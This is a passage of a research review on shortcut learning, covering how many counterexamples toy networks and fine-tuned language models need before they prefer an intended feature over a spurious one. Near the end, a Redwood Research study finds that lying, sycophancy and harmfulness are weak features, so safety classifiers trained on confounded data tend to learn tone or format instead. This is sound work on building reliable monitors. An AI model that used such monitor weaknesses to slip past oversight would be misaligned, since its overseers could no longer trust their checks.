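When the target was the number 1, which is slightly easier to extract than the shortcut, the network made no errors on any group once 0.1% of the training data (200 examples) was shortcut-only. This included target-only examples, which it had never seen in training. When the target was "first number equals last", the hardest by the paper's measurements, the network failed to learn that the target alone determines the answer, even when a large share of the data was shortcut-only. In general, harder targets had higher error at every rate of shortcut-only examples, as the hypothesis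 predicts.

The hard-target networks failed only partly. Lovering and colleagues note that all of them eventually detected the target when the sequence also contained a 2, but they went wrong when the 2 was missing. In these training sets, every sequence without a 2 has the answer no, so the rule "yes when both features are present" fits the data perfectly even when half of the examples are shortcut-only.

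A network can thus drop the shortcut without adopting the target. Here, dropping the shortcut means no longer treating a 2 as sufficient for a yes, and adopting the target means answering yes to the target with or without a 2. Shortcut-only examples can force a network to drop the shortcut, but whether it then adopts the target depends on its inductive bias. In these experiments, networks adopted the easy target but not the hardest one. Lovering and colleagues calculated threshold rates for language models without target-only test examples, so those rates show when a model stops making shortcut-only errors. A model could reach such a threshold while still requiring the shortcut for a yes.

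The evidence for a graded relation between difficulty and counterexamples is weaker than it appears. Relative extractability was about 1.3 for the easy target and between 0.001 and 0.002 for the other three, so the experiment compared one easy target with three very hard ones and tested nothing in between. Overfitting also inflated the description lengths of the hard targets. The experiment shows that a large gap in difficulty matters, but it can't show how the required rate of counterexamples changes as the gap narrows.

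The studies differ on which feature is hardest, but this is mildly reassuring, because in each study the target that measured as hardest for the networks was one they had trouble learning. In the regressions of Jha and colleagues, the four targets rank in the same order by accuracy on counterexamples as by description length, with adjacent duplicates hardest on both. Lovering and colleagues single out their hardest target, "first equals last", for failing despite plentiful counterexamples. If difficulty were a fixed property of the features, one of the two studies should have found a mismatch between measurement and behaviour.

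### A dropped shortcut can remain inside the network

A network that no longer answers by the shortcut may still represent it. Joshi and colleagues tested this on a similar task, with sequences of ten numbers and a vocabulary of 1,000. In one version, the answer was yes if the first two numbers were equal, whether or not the sequence contained a 2. In the other, the answer was yes if either the first two numbers were equal or the sequence contained a 2, but not both, so the network had to detect the 2 but couldn't answer from it alone.

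They trained LSTMs on datasets that varied in how strongly the 2 correlated with the answer, then measured how easily a linear probe could extract the 2 from the last layer. The 2 became harder to extract as the correlation weakened if it was irrelevant to the answer, but stayed easy to extract even with no correlation if the answer depended on it. So finding word overlap with a probe after a language model's corrective training is poor evidence that the training failed, because the label also partly depends on word overlap.

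Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in *Complexity Matters* that a network can keep a shortcut it doesn't need. Their inputs were lists of +1s and −1s, and in one version each feature was a parity, meaning whether the number of −1s in a certain part of the list was even or odd. A parity over more positions is harder to learn, so they could set the difficulty of the target and the shortcut separately. In a typical run, the shortcut covered 4 positions, the target covered 10, and the two agreed on 90% of examples. The network formed two largely separate groups of neurons, one for each feature, and the shortcut's group persisted after the network learned the target. This result is compatible with that of Joshi and colleagues, because they found that irrelevant shortcuts faded mainly in networks trained with weak correlations.

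### How far the results extend

Toy tasks are useful for showing that an effect is possible and for isolating its cause, because the experimenter knows which feature determines the label, can produce any number of target-only examples, and can change one count at a time. The results above therefore establish that shortcut-only examples can remove an error without teaching the intended rule, and that this depends heavily on which target the network must learn. The percentages are less general because they depend on the training procedure.

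One reason is the length of training. The April version stopped training once the error had not improved for five passes through the data. Qiu and colleagues instead gave their networks a continuous supply of new examples. The networks learned the target more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or the correlation was stronger, and the delay grew suddenly beyond a certain strength of correlation. But even when only 1% of examples were counterexamples, divided between the two kinds, the network eventually learned the target perfectly. A rate of counterexamples that looks insufficient in a fixed training set may therefore be enough with more data and longer training.

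The usual advice to include more counterexamples does not always hold, and very long training can even reverse it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained for 15,000 passes through 16,384 examples. A run counted as successful if, at any checkpoint, the network was right on all 2,048 test examples that contradicted the shortcut. In some of these settings, a larger majority of shortcut-consistent training examples helped the network learn the intended rule.

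The optimiser, the procedure that uses errors to update the weights, also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, on the Boolean data that Qiu and colleagues designed. Networks trained with Adam used the target more and the shortcut less, and had significantly higher test accuracy. The LSTMs in the number-sequence experiments were also trained with Adam, so they might have needed even more counterexamples with plain gradient descent.

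These experiments differ most from practical language systems in their starting point. An LSTM with random weights has to learn how to compare two numbers from the task itself, whereas a pretrained model may extract a feature that looks complex to a person nearly as easily as a single word.

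## Experiments on fine-tuned language models

Two studies examined how much contrary evidence pretrained models need to override a shortcut. Lovering and colleagues (2021) varied the features to test whether their relative extractability predicts the amount needed. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) varied how much text the models had been pretrained on.

### Twenty pairs of features

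In the language experiments of Lovering and colleagues, a model has to decide whether an English sentence is grammatical. They chose this task because linguistic theory says exactly what the target feature is. Simple artificial grammars generated the sentences, which test three rules:

- A verb must agree with its subject, as in "the girls are playing".
- Words such as "ever" and "any" need a suitable context, typically a negation. "No girl ever played" is grammatical, but "a girl ever played" is not.
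- A verb that normally needs an object can lack one if a word such as "what" stands in for it. "I know what you recognized" is grammatical, but "I know that you recognized" is not.

The researchers then made the grammatical training sentences share an irrelevant property, such as greater length, the present tense, singular nouns or a particular word. They combined rules, shortcuts and simpler or more complex sentence structures to make 20 datasets. Each dataset counts as one pair of features, although one has no added shortcut.

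In the pair below, the target is that the subject agrees with the verb, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. ("Wound" here means "injure".)

| Group | Sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | grammatical |
| Neither | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | ungrammatical |
| Shortcut-only | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | ungrammatical |
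| Target-only | The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. | grammatical |

A model that relies on the shortcut accepts the third sentence because "lawyer" is singular. The fourth sentence is only for illustration, because the experiments don't use target-only sentences in training or testing.

The training data started as 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. Shortcut-only sentences then made up 0%, 0.1% (two sentences), 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the data, with three runs at each rate. The five models were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 (an early model that generates text from left to right), T5 (pretrained to turn one text into another) and an LSTM that started from GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors that don't vary with context.

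### The threshold rate

Lovering and colleagues define the threshold rate as the lowest tested rate of shortcut-only examples at which a model's F-score exceeds 0.99. The F-score combines two kinds of error:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of grammatical sentences that the model accepts, $FN$ the number that it rejects, and $FP$ the number of ungrammatical sentences that it accepts. The test set has 1,000 sentences from each of the three available groups. A model that follows the shortcut perfectly accepts all 1,000 shortcut-only sentences and scores 2,000/3,000, or 0.67. A model that classifies every other sentence correctly can accept at most 20 shortcut-only sentences and still score above 0.99.

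The threshold rate is measured on a coarse scale, so a model that fails at 1% and passes at 5% gets a threshold rate of 5%, even if 1.5% would have been enough. The analysis therefore uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the 20 pairs are ordered on each measure. It would be −1 if the threshold rate always fell as relative extractability rose, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

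| Model | Relative extractability | Target's description length alone | Shortcut's description length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.14 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with GloVe | −0.58 | 0.36 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

All five correlations with relative extractability are negative, as the two-factor hypothesis predicts.

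The ratio predicts better than the target's description length alone because shortcuts paired with the same target can differ greatly in how easy they are to extract. In the simpler sentences with missing objects, for example, sentence length was easier to extract than the target, while whether the nouns were singular was harder. The target's description length is the same in both cases, so it can't account for differences in how likely a model is to override each shortcut.

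The comparison with the shortcut's description length is much closer. The ratio is clearly better for T5 and somewhat better for BERT, but for RoBERTa the difference is only 0.01, too small to be meaningful with 20 pairs. The choice of features probably explains this. Within each model, the targets' description lengths differ by less than a factor of ten, while the shortcuts' differ by a factor of at least 15, and by more than 250 in two of the models. Most of the variation in the ratio therefore comes from the shortcut. The experiment gives good support for the claim that an easy shortcut raises the amount of training evidence needed, but weaker support for the claim that a hard target does too.

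Most of the predictive power comes from the shortcut's description length, which reduces the worry that the prediction is circular. That worry applies mainly to the target's description length, so the correlations can't come mainly from measuring the same task twice.

Lovering and colleagues repeated the analysis with the area under the validation loss curve in place of description length. The ratio's correlation strengthened to −0.81 for T5, weakened to −0.64 for BERT and was near zero for the LSTM, at 0.02. The LSTM's results are hard to interpret because it could learn the target in isolation for only 11 of the 20 pairs. BERT and T5 learned it for all 20, with over 99% accuracy.

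T5 generally needed more counterexamples than BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. This may be weak evidence about T5 itself, because the researchers had trouble fine-tuning it in the text-to-text format used in its pretraining and added a classification layer instead.

### When no counterexamples are needed

When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models trained on confounded data learned to avoid shortcut errors. This suggests that a shortcut in the data isn't always a problem, and that dataset designers could save effort by first checking whether the shortcut is easier to extract.

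However, the experiment had no target-only test sentences, so it can't show that these models would also accept a grammatical sentence that lacks the shortcut, such as the one about the teachers of the lawyers.

The fine-tuned models generally made few errors on ordinary sentences at every rate, whereas in the number-sequence experiments a few shortcut-only examples often lowered accuracy on ordinary examples. Pretraining may well explain the difference, since a model that already represents grammatical agreement has less need to memorise accidental regularities.

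Lovering and colleagues conclude that when two features differ enough in extractability, fine-tuning may leave the one that is harder to extract unused, even though the model could learn it. They also propose that a representation encodes a feature well enough when the feature is as available to the model as surface properties of the text.

They caution that these are only correlations, and suggest testing for a causal link by training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make syntactic features easier to extract before fine-tuning. The 20 pairs were also limited in variety, because they come from three grammatical rules and a handful of shortcut types. If something else about the length shortcuts, for example, made them hard to override, it would affect several pairs at once.

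Another limitation is that the measure relies on training, whereas people often use current language models by putting a few examples in a prompt, without changing any weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that extending extractability to this kind of learning is not straightforward.

### Varying the amount of pretraining

Warstadt and colleagues built a test set called MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set. It combines four targets with five shortcuts, for 20 confounded tasks. The targets are linguistic:

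- The sentence contains an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept".
- It contains an adjective.
- Its main verb ends in "-ing".
- It has a control construction, such as "Sue is eager to sleep", where Sue is the one who is eager. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks similar but doesn't count, because "likely" doesn't describe Sue.

The shortcuts are surface features: whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is in title case.

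If the target feature is an adjective and the shortcut is the word "the", then "the big dog barked" has both features and "a dog barked" has neither. A model trained only on such sentences could learn either rule. The test uses sentences like "a big dog barked" and "the dog barked", which the two rules label differently. The choice of target is a convention, because sorting sentences by "the" also fits the confounded training data. The test therefore measures which feature the model tends to use when either would fit.

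The score, called the linguistic bias score, is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels given by the target. The test set has equal numbers of target-only and shortcut-only sentences. If $a$ is the accuracy on the first kind and $b$ the accuracy on the second, the score becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{a + b - 1}{\sqrt{1 - (a-b)^2}}$$

A model that always follows the target scores 1, and one that always follows the shortcut scores −1. A score near 0 could come from guessing or from a model that accepts a sentence only when both features are present. Such a model rejects every test sentence, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and its score is undefined but counts as 0 by convention.

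The researchers pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the public model RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion words. Each fine-tuning set had about 10,000 sentences, and counterexamples replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of them. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, they used both kinds of counterexample. They fine-tuned each model 267 times, using three learning rates for each of the nine control tasks and for each of the 20 confounded tasks at all four counterexample rates. This made 3,471 runs in total.

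Test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, and they used new words where a feature depended on particular words. A model therefore could not do well by memorising a template or a list of irregular verbs.

| Pretraining text | Preference with no counterexamples | Counterexample rate at which the target overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | shortcut | not reached at 1% |
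| 10 million words | shortcut | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | shortcut | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | shortcut | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion words | mixed, often the target | around 0% |

More pretraining therefore reduces the evidence needed in fine-tuning. Models pretrained on 10 million words needed between 30 and 100 counterexamples, and those pretrained on 1 billion words needed between 10 and 30. A hundredfold increase in pretraining text thus reduced the number of labelled sentences needed per task by fewer than 100. For anyone who can write those sentences, doing so is more efficient than adding pretraining text, but pretraining helps with many tasks at once, including ones whose shortcuts nobody has noticed.

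The models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words are the easiest to compare, because they all have the same architecture and 125 million parameters. The models trained on 1 million words have only 45 million parameters, which may have contributed to their failure. RoBERTa-base was trained on more text, but that text also included news articles and web pages, so the variety of its data could matter too.

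The table also averages over very different tasks. When the target was an irregular verb and the shortcut was title case, models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 1% counterexamples, while RoBERTa-base needed 0.1%, or ten sentences. Models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case but never adopted the verb rule, so pretrained models, too, can drop a shortcut without adopting the target.

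### Representing a feature and preferring it

The nine control tasks, in which only one feature predicts the label, tested whether the models could detect each feature. Most models did almost perfectly, including those with little pretraining, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and control constructions. Warstadt and colleagues excluded runs in which a model had failed the relevant control task, so an inability to detect the features doesn't explain the preference for shortcuts.

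"Learning Which Features Matter" concludes that models learn to represent linguistic features from little pretraining text but need far more to learn to prefer them over surface features. Models could often detect the tested linguistic features after pretraining on 1 million or 10 million words, but it took around 30 billion words before they regularly preferred those features when the fine-tuning data contained no counterexamples to the surface feature.

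The two-factor hypothesis suggests another explanation for the same gap. Control tasks and probe accuracy both show whether a model can learn a feature, but not how quickly. Pretraining might therefore keep making linguistic features easier to extract long after control scores have reached their maximum. On this view, a model comes to prefer the target feature once it is easy enough to extract compared with the shortcut, without separately learning which features matter.

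The MSGS experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, because they didn't include measurements of description length. Measuring it for each feature at each amount of pretraining would help. If relative extractability rose steadily with pretraining and predicted the transition points, there would be little need to propose a separately learned preference.

One result seems to conflict with the extractability account. Even with no counterexamples, most models in MSGS preferred the linguistic target to sentence length, although they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic target. Yet sentence length was usually very easy to extract in the data of Lovering and colleagues. The two studies varied length in different ways, so the conflict may not be real, but it shows why extractability needs to be measured in the actual data, even for a feature that looks simple to a person.

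A preference for the target in MSGS also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on harder tasks. RoBERTa-base had the strongest linguistic bias of the 13 models, but it still uses shortcuts in natural language inference. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that the target there is much harder because it combines syntax, meaning and knowledge of the world. They had tried including a slightly harder feature in MSGS, whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, but dropped it when only RoBERTa-base could pass the control task.

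### How far the two studies can be compared

| | Grammaticality tasks | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between models | Type of model | Mainly the amount of pretraining |
| How researchers check the features | Description length | Pass or fail on a control task |
| Counterexamples in training | Shortcut-only | Both kinds |
| Highest counterexample rate | 50% | 1% |
| Sentences at a rate of 0.1% | 2 | 10 |
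| Test examples that separate the rules | Shortcut-only | Both kinds |

The threshold rates in the grammaticality tasks aren't directly comparable to the transition points in MSGS. In the grammaticality tasks, a model passes when it stops making shortcut-only errors. In MSGS, it must also classify target-only sentences correctly, but it sees some of them in training. The grammaticality threshold is an F-score above 0.99, which requires near-perfect performance, while the MSGS transition is the point where the target rule becomes more common than the shortcut rule across many runs.

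Neither design can separate the number of counterexamples from their rate, because number and rate rise together in both studies. This makes it risky to apply the percentages to a real dataset. The 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule make up about 0.07% of its training set, which is below the lowest nonzero rate in either study, but they outnumber the counterexamples in any MSGS training set.

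### MSGS in the BabyLM challenge

The main later use of MSGS was the first BabyLM challenge, in 2023. Participants pretrained language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives scores on six MSGS tasks without counterexamples for the entries and for two models with far more pretraining, RoBERTa-base and Llama 2 (released in 2023, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text). ELC-BERT and Contextualizer, the two entries in the table, won their tracks and used about 100 million words.

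| Target and shortcut | Llama 2 | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction, "the" present | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction, "the" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb in "-ing", "the" present | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb in "-ing", "the" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective, "the" present | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
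| Adjective, "the" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| **Average** | **−0.24** | **−0.37** | **0.10** | **0.24** |

Llama 2 had the most pretraining, but its average preference for linguistic features is negative, so the amount of pretraining is not all that matters. Its preference also depends heavily on the pair of features. It almost always chose the control construction over the presence of "the", but almost always chose word order over the form of the main verb. ELC-BERT did nearly the reverse on these two tasks.

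The scores for RoBERTa-base also partly conflict with the 2020 results. Warstadt and colleagues had found it striking that this model usually preferred linguistic features to the presence of "the", even when the linguistic feature was the form of the main verb. In the challenge, it scored −0.95 on the task pairing those two features. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the organisers had removed all examples with words that were rare or missing in the smaller BabyLM corpus, but such a large change suggests that the preference was fragile.

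*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* credits the two positive averages to ELC-BERT's architecture and to Contextualizer's handling of its training data. Repetition may also have contributed. ELC-BERT went through its corpus more than 450 times, and Contextualizer recombined pieces of text in 40 different ways, producing as many training samples as a corpus of 4 billion words would. Both therefore had far more training than the size of their corpora suggests. Recombination probably helped beyond the effect of repetition, since it worked better overall than 40 passes through the same samples.

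However, the high scores may partly reflect luck and selection. The challenge's software used the same data to choose settings and to report results. Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, avoided this and averaged 15 fine-tuning runs for each of five architectures, at both corpus sizes. All ten averages were between −0.43 and −0.77, which indicates a preference for shortcuts. His own model, BootBERT, averaged −0.68 with 100 million words, although its official score in the challenge was −0.22. Runs of the same model also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 in one case. But *Not all layers are equally as important* (2023), which introduced ELC-BERT, reports a significant gain of 0.16 over the architecture ELC-BERT was based on, so some of the improvement is probably real.

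Increasing the corpus from 10 million to 100 million words had little consistent effect in these runs. The average rose by 0.19 for one architecture and by about 0.1 for two others, and hardly changed for the remaining two. This fits the 2020 results, where models trained on corpora of these two sizes also preferred shortcuts on confounded data and differed little in how many counterexamples they needed.

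The BabyLM tasks included no counterexamples, so they tested the models' initial preferences but not how much evidence would change them. The evaluation tasks described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) no longer included MSGS. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the challenge would continue with the same limits of 10 million and 100 million words, but the official 2026 tasks listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) don't include MSGS either.

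## Contests between pairs of features in recent language models

The grammaticality tasks and MSGS each covered 20 pairs of features and used models from 2020 or earlier. In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tested 663 pairs from a set of 37 features. They did most of this work on Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that Alibaba released in 2025. Their main finding is that one number per feature is usually enough to predict which of two features a model learns from confounded data.

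### How a contest works

Each contest sets two binary features of a passage against each other. In one contest, the features are language (Spanish or English) and code (source code or prose). The researchers trained a classifier to put Spanish code in class X and English prose in class Y, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, class X | test |
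| **English** | test | training, class Y |

A classifier that sorts text by language puts Spanish prose in class X and English code in class Y. One that sorts by whether the text is code does the opposite. The fine-tuned model sorted by language. So, as in MSGS without counterexamples, a contest measures which feature the model prefers.

The researchers also ran each pair with the correlation reversed (in this example, English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Many of the 37 features concern style or structure, such as hedging, formality, or telling a story instead of explaining a topic. Some concern content, such as whether a passage makes false claims or gives harmful advice. Others are mechanical, such as writing entirely in capital letters, inserting one emoji, or using leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits ("l34rn").

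Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. The topics for both classes came from the same pool, so a classifier couldn't tell the classes apart by topic.

The study compared three kinds of classifier. The first was a fine-tuned model, which answered X or Y after the passage and whose weights could all change during training. The other two were linear probes, which used the activations of the unchanged model, the numbers that make up its internal representation. One probe used activations averaged over the whole passage, and the other used only those at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

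### One number per feature

The researchers used log-odds to measure how decisively a feature wins. If a classifier gives probability $p$ to the answer that fits feature A and $1-p$ to the answer that fits feature B, the log-odds for A are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, measured in nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and an increase of 2.3 nats multiplies them by about ten. The margin of a contest is the average of the log-odds in the two test combinations.

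Each feature then gets a feature strength $s$, chosen so that the difference between two strengths comes as close as possible to the margin:

$$\text{margin of A over B} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Chess ratings work the same way, with one number per player and the difference predicting the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that language has a strength of 9, code 3 and hedging −1. Language should then beat code by 6 nats, or odds of about 400 to 1. The actual log-odds might be 7 on Spanish prose and 5 on English code, which average to 6. Code should beat hedging by 4 nats, and language should beat hedging by 10, the sum of the other two margins. If a model's preference depended on the particular pairing, the margins would not add up like this.

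The researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated each feature's strength from the remaining pairs, and used those strengths to predict the winner of the missing pair. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time in fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. If the winners had been random, a quarter of all trios would have formed a circle, with each feature beating one of the others.

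Passage length and layout predicted the winner at best barely better than chance. A predictor based only on which words occur did somewhat better, at about 67%, but this is unsurprising because some features, such as Spanish, consist largely of different vocabulary.

Feature strengths are estimated from the contests themselves, whereas extractability is measured for each feature in isolation, so the strengths summarise a model's preferences without explaining them. The result still supports an assumption behind the two-factor hypothesis, because relative extractability also uses one number per feature. Its logarithm is the logarithm of the shortcut's description length minus that of the target's, which has the same form as the difference between two feature strengths. Measuring description lengths for these 37 features would show whether those lengths account for the strengths.

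### Predicting strength from activations

The researchers found one quantity, the activation difference, that predicts a feature's strength before any training. It is the distance between the model's average activations on passages with one value of the feature and its average activations on passages with the other value, with the second feature balanced so that it cancels out. The activation difference predicts strength well for the probe that averages over the passage, and simple algebra explains why.

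Suppose a passage's activations are a common baseline $\mu$ plus a contribution from each feature, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the average changes that features A and B produce:

$$h = \mu \pm \tfrac{1}{2}u_A \pm \tfrac{1}{2}u_B$$

One training class has a plus sign for both features and the other has a minus sign for both, so the class averages differ by $u_A + u_B$. A simple linear probe scores a new passage by how far it lies in that direction from the baseline. For a test passage with a plus sign for A and a minus sign for B, the score is

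$$(u_A + u_B)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(u_A - u_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert u_A\rVert^2 - \lVert u_B\rVert^2\right)$$

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further, and the margin is a difference between two numbers, one for each feature. Reversing the correlation gives the same result. Real activations fit this model only roughly, because the combined effect of two features isn't simply the sum of their separate effects.

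A feature's strength in fine-tuning is harder to predict. Its rank correlation with activation difference was 0.63 when activations were averaged over the passage and 0.85 when they were taken at the point where the model answers. Planted words and other mechanical marks were much stronger in fine-tuning than predicted from their averaged activations. This may be because a single odd word hardly changes the average over a passage, but a model can learn to attend to that word alone. The researchers suggest a similar explanation, though they could not establish the cause.

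A probe's feature preferences therefore only partly predict what the same model will learn in fine-tuning. Across all 37 features, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.63.

### Strong and weak features

Leetspeak and the language of the text were among the strongest features, probably because they affect nearly every word. Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model a flat, factual-sounding passage about ocean tides in which every sentence was false. The model classified the passage by its tone rather than its falsehoods, favoring "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1.

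If most of the examples of lying used to train a lie-detecting classifier also share a tone or format, the classifier will probably learn the tone or format.

Rewriting passages to make the losing feature more extreme helped it only a little. In fine-tuning, the margin moved towards that feature by 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse 58% of near-ties but not the contests with a clear winner. For probes, the average change was 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in only one of 663 contests.

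The rankings were similar in other models. The researchers repeated 100 of the pairs on larger Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, which come from other developers. The probe rankings correlated with the original ranking at 0.98 to 0.99, and the fine-tuning rankings at 0.82 to 0.92, with the lowest fine-tuning correlation in the largest model. The ranking also largely held when the researchers trained reward models or used preference training instead of ordinary labels.

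They also tested the safety-related features on Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with 27 billion parameters. All of these features became stronger in fine-tuning, harmfulness by a large amount and the others by less, but most were still weak. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also worked well at this size. Lying may have been weak in the smaller model partly because a model that often can't tell whether a claim is false can't easily learn to classify by falsehood. But that can't be the whole explanation if lying stays weak in a model that knows much more.

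### How much contrary evidence was enough

The contests above use confounded data. The researchers also added counterexamples from both missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature. For both fine-tuning and probes, the results depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction of the training set.

This agrees with the dataset-size experiment of Jha and colleagues, and the agreement is more convincing because the two studies used such different learners. One possible reason is that each counterexample adds to the penalty for keeping the shortcut rule, however many ordinary examples surround it. Still, Jha and colleagues found exceptions in their largest training sets, so the number of counterexamples may not be the only thing that matters at every scale.

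If the number of counterexamples matters rather than their percentage, percentages from one dataset are a poor guide to another, since 0.1% means two sentences in the grammaticality tasks but about 390 in MNLI. The tiny share of MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule is then also a less likely cause of BERT's failure, because far fewer counterexamples were enough in MSGS. The difficulty of learning inference and the crude negation rule that covers half of those MNLI pairs are better explanations.

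Another experiment added one whole missing combination to the training data and kept the other for testing. Suppose the intended feature is code and the shortcut is Spanish. The classifier then trains on Spanish code in class X, and on English prose and Spanish prose in class Y. The Spanish prose examples are shortcut-only, and the English code examples kept for testing are target-only.

A rule based on language alone no longer fits the training data. But the rule "class X if the passage is both Spanish and code" still fits perfectly, and it misclassifies English code. Lovering and colleagues encountered the same problem with hard targets in number sequences.

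Across the 663 pairs, training on the third combination moved nearly every contest towards the weaker, intended feature by 10 to 20 nats. In 69% of cases, the classifier then got the fourth combination right without having trained on it. The classifier failed systematically when the original strength gap exceeded about 12.7 nats, or odds of more than 300,000 to 1. These failures were largely confined to lying and other safety-related behaviours. When the shortcut was leetspeak, training on the third combination had almost no effect.

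This adds to the evidence from number sequences, which included no targets of intermediate difficulty. Here the gaps in feature strength vary widely, and the same kind of evidence is enough for most small and moderate gaps but not for the largest. The two-factor hypothesis predicts this pattern, if feature strength is a fair substitute for extractability. For a weak feature such as lying, someone building a classifier would be unwise to collect only one kind of counterexample and rely on the model to generalize to the others.

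### When the strengths mislead

If each feature is scored with a single number, the predicted winner is the same whichever way the two features are correlated, but in fine-tuning the winner sometimes changes. A model trained on confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. Reversing the correlation also changed the winner between sycophancy and hedging, and between argumentative structure and a planted string. These changes usually occurred when the model's activations for the two features were correlated, but some correlated pairs kept the same winner, and the researchers found no conclusive explanation. Reversing the correlation had almost no effect on probes, as the algebra above suggests.

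When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs ended with the model giving the same answer to nearly every passage, so it used neither feature. Repeating the training on the same data could also change which feature won. The margin can't distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from an even contest between the features. If a model always answers X, its answer matches one feature in the first test combination and the other feature in the second, so the average is close to zero.

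The ranking also became less reliable with more than two features. When the researchers trained on six correlated features at once, the fine-tuning and probe results no longer fully agreed, and the extent of the disagreement depended on which layer was probed. This may be the most important limitation in practice, because natural datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

AI agents carried out most of the experiments, which a person designed, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. According to the write-up, it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but the overall story has about an 80% chance of being correct. The main worry is the automatically written passages, which the author only spot-checked. The same 37 features recur throughout, so an unnoticed flaw in these passages could affect many contests. The high accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't rule this out, because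 a flaw in how the passages express a feature would make that feature stronger or weaker in every contest.

### Choosing a feature from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, and those examples can be confounded in the same way as training data.

The Redwood researchers tried this on 32 pairs. The ranking again correlated at about 0.63 with the fine-tuning ranking, but the margins were roughly a sixth as large. This is weak evidence, because Qwen3-1.7B can barely learn a classification task from a prompt.

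*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, by Si, Friedman and colleagues, tested two much larger models in January 2023: the base version of GPT-3 and a version trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, and the labels were just 0 and 1. In the test examples, the two features predicted different labels.

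Both models strongly preferred the sentiment of a review to features such as its length or whether it contained the word "food". On tasks that involve a pair of texts, such as natural language inference, the base model tended to use the alternative feature, while the instruction-tuned model preferred the standard task. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks.

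They then replaced half of the examples with counterexamples that supported one feature. The table shows how often each model followed the alternative feature on MNLI before and after eight of the 16 examples were changed to support it.

| Alternative to the inference label | Base, ambiguous | Base, half counterexamples | Tuned, ambiguous | Tuned, half counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 88% | 90% | 29% | 66% |
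| Government text or telephone call | 89% | 97% | 40% | 85% |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52% | 67% | 27% | 40% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 42% | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Word overlap | 70% | 69% | 39% | 52% |

For the instruction-tuned model, counterexamples worked well when the alternative was the type of text, but poorly when it was length, negation or word overlap. BERT, by contrast, learned word overlap easily in fine-tuning. How easily a model learns a feature in fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to how easily it picks up that feature from a prompt, although the two models also differ in size and training.

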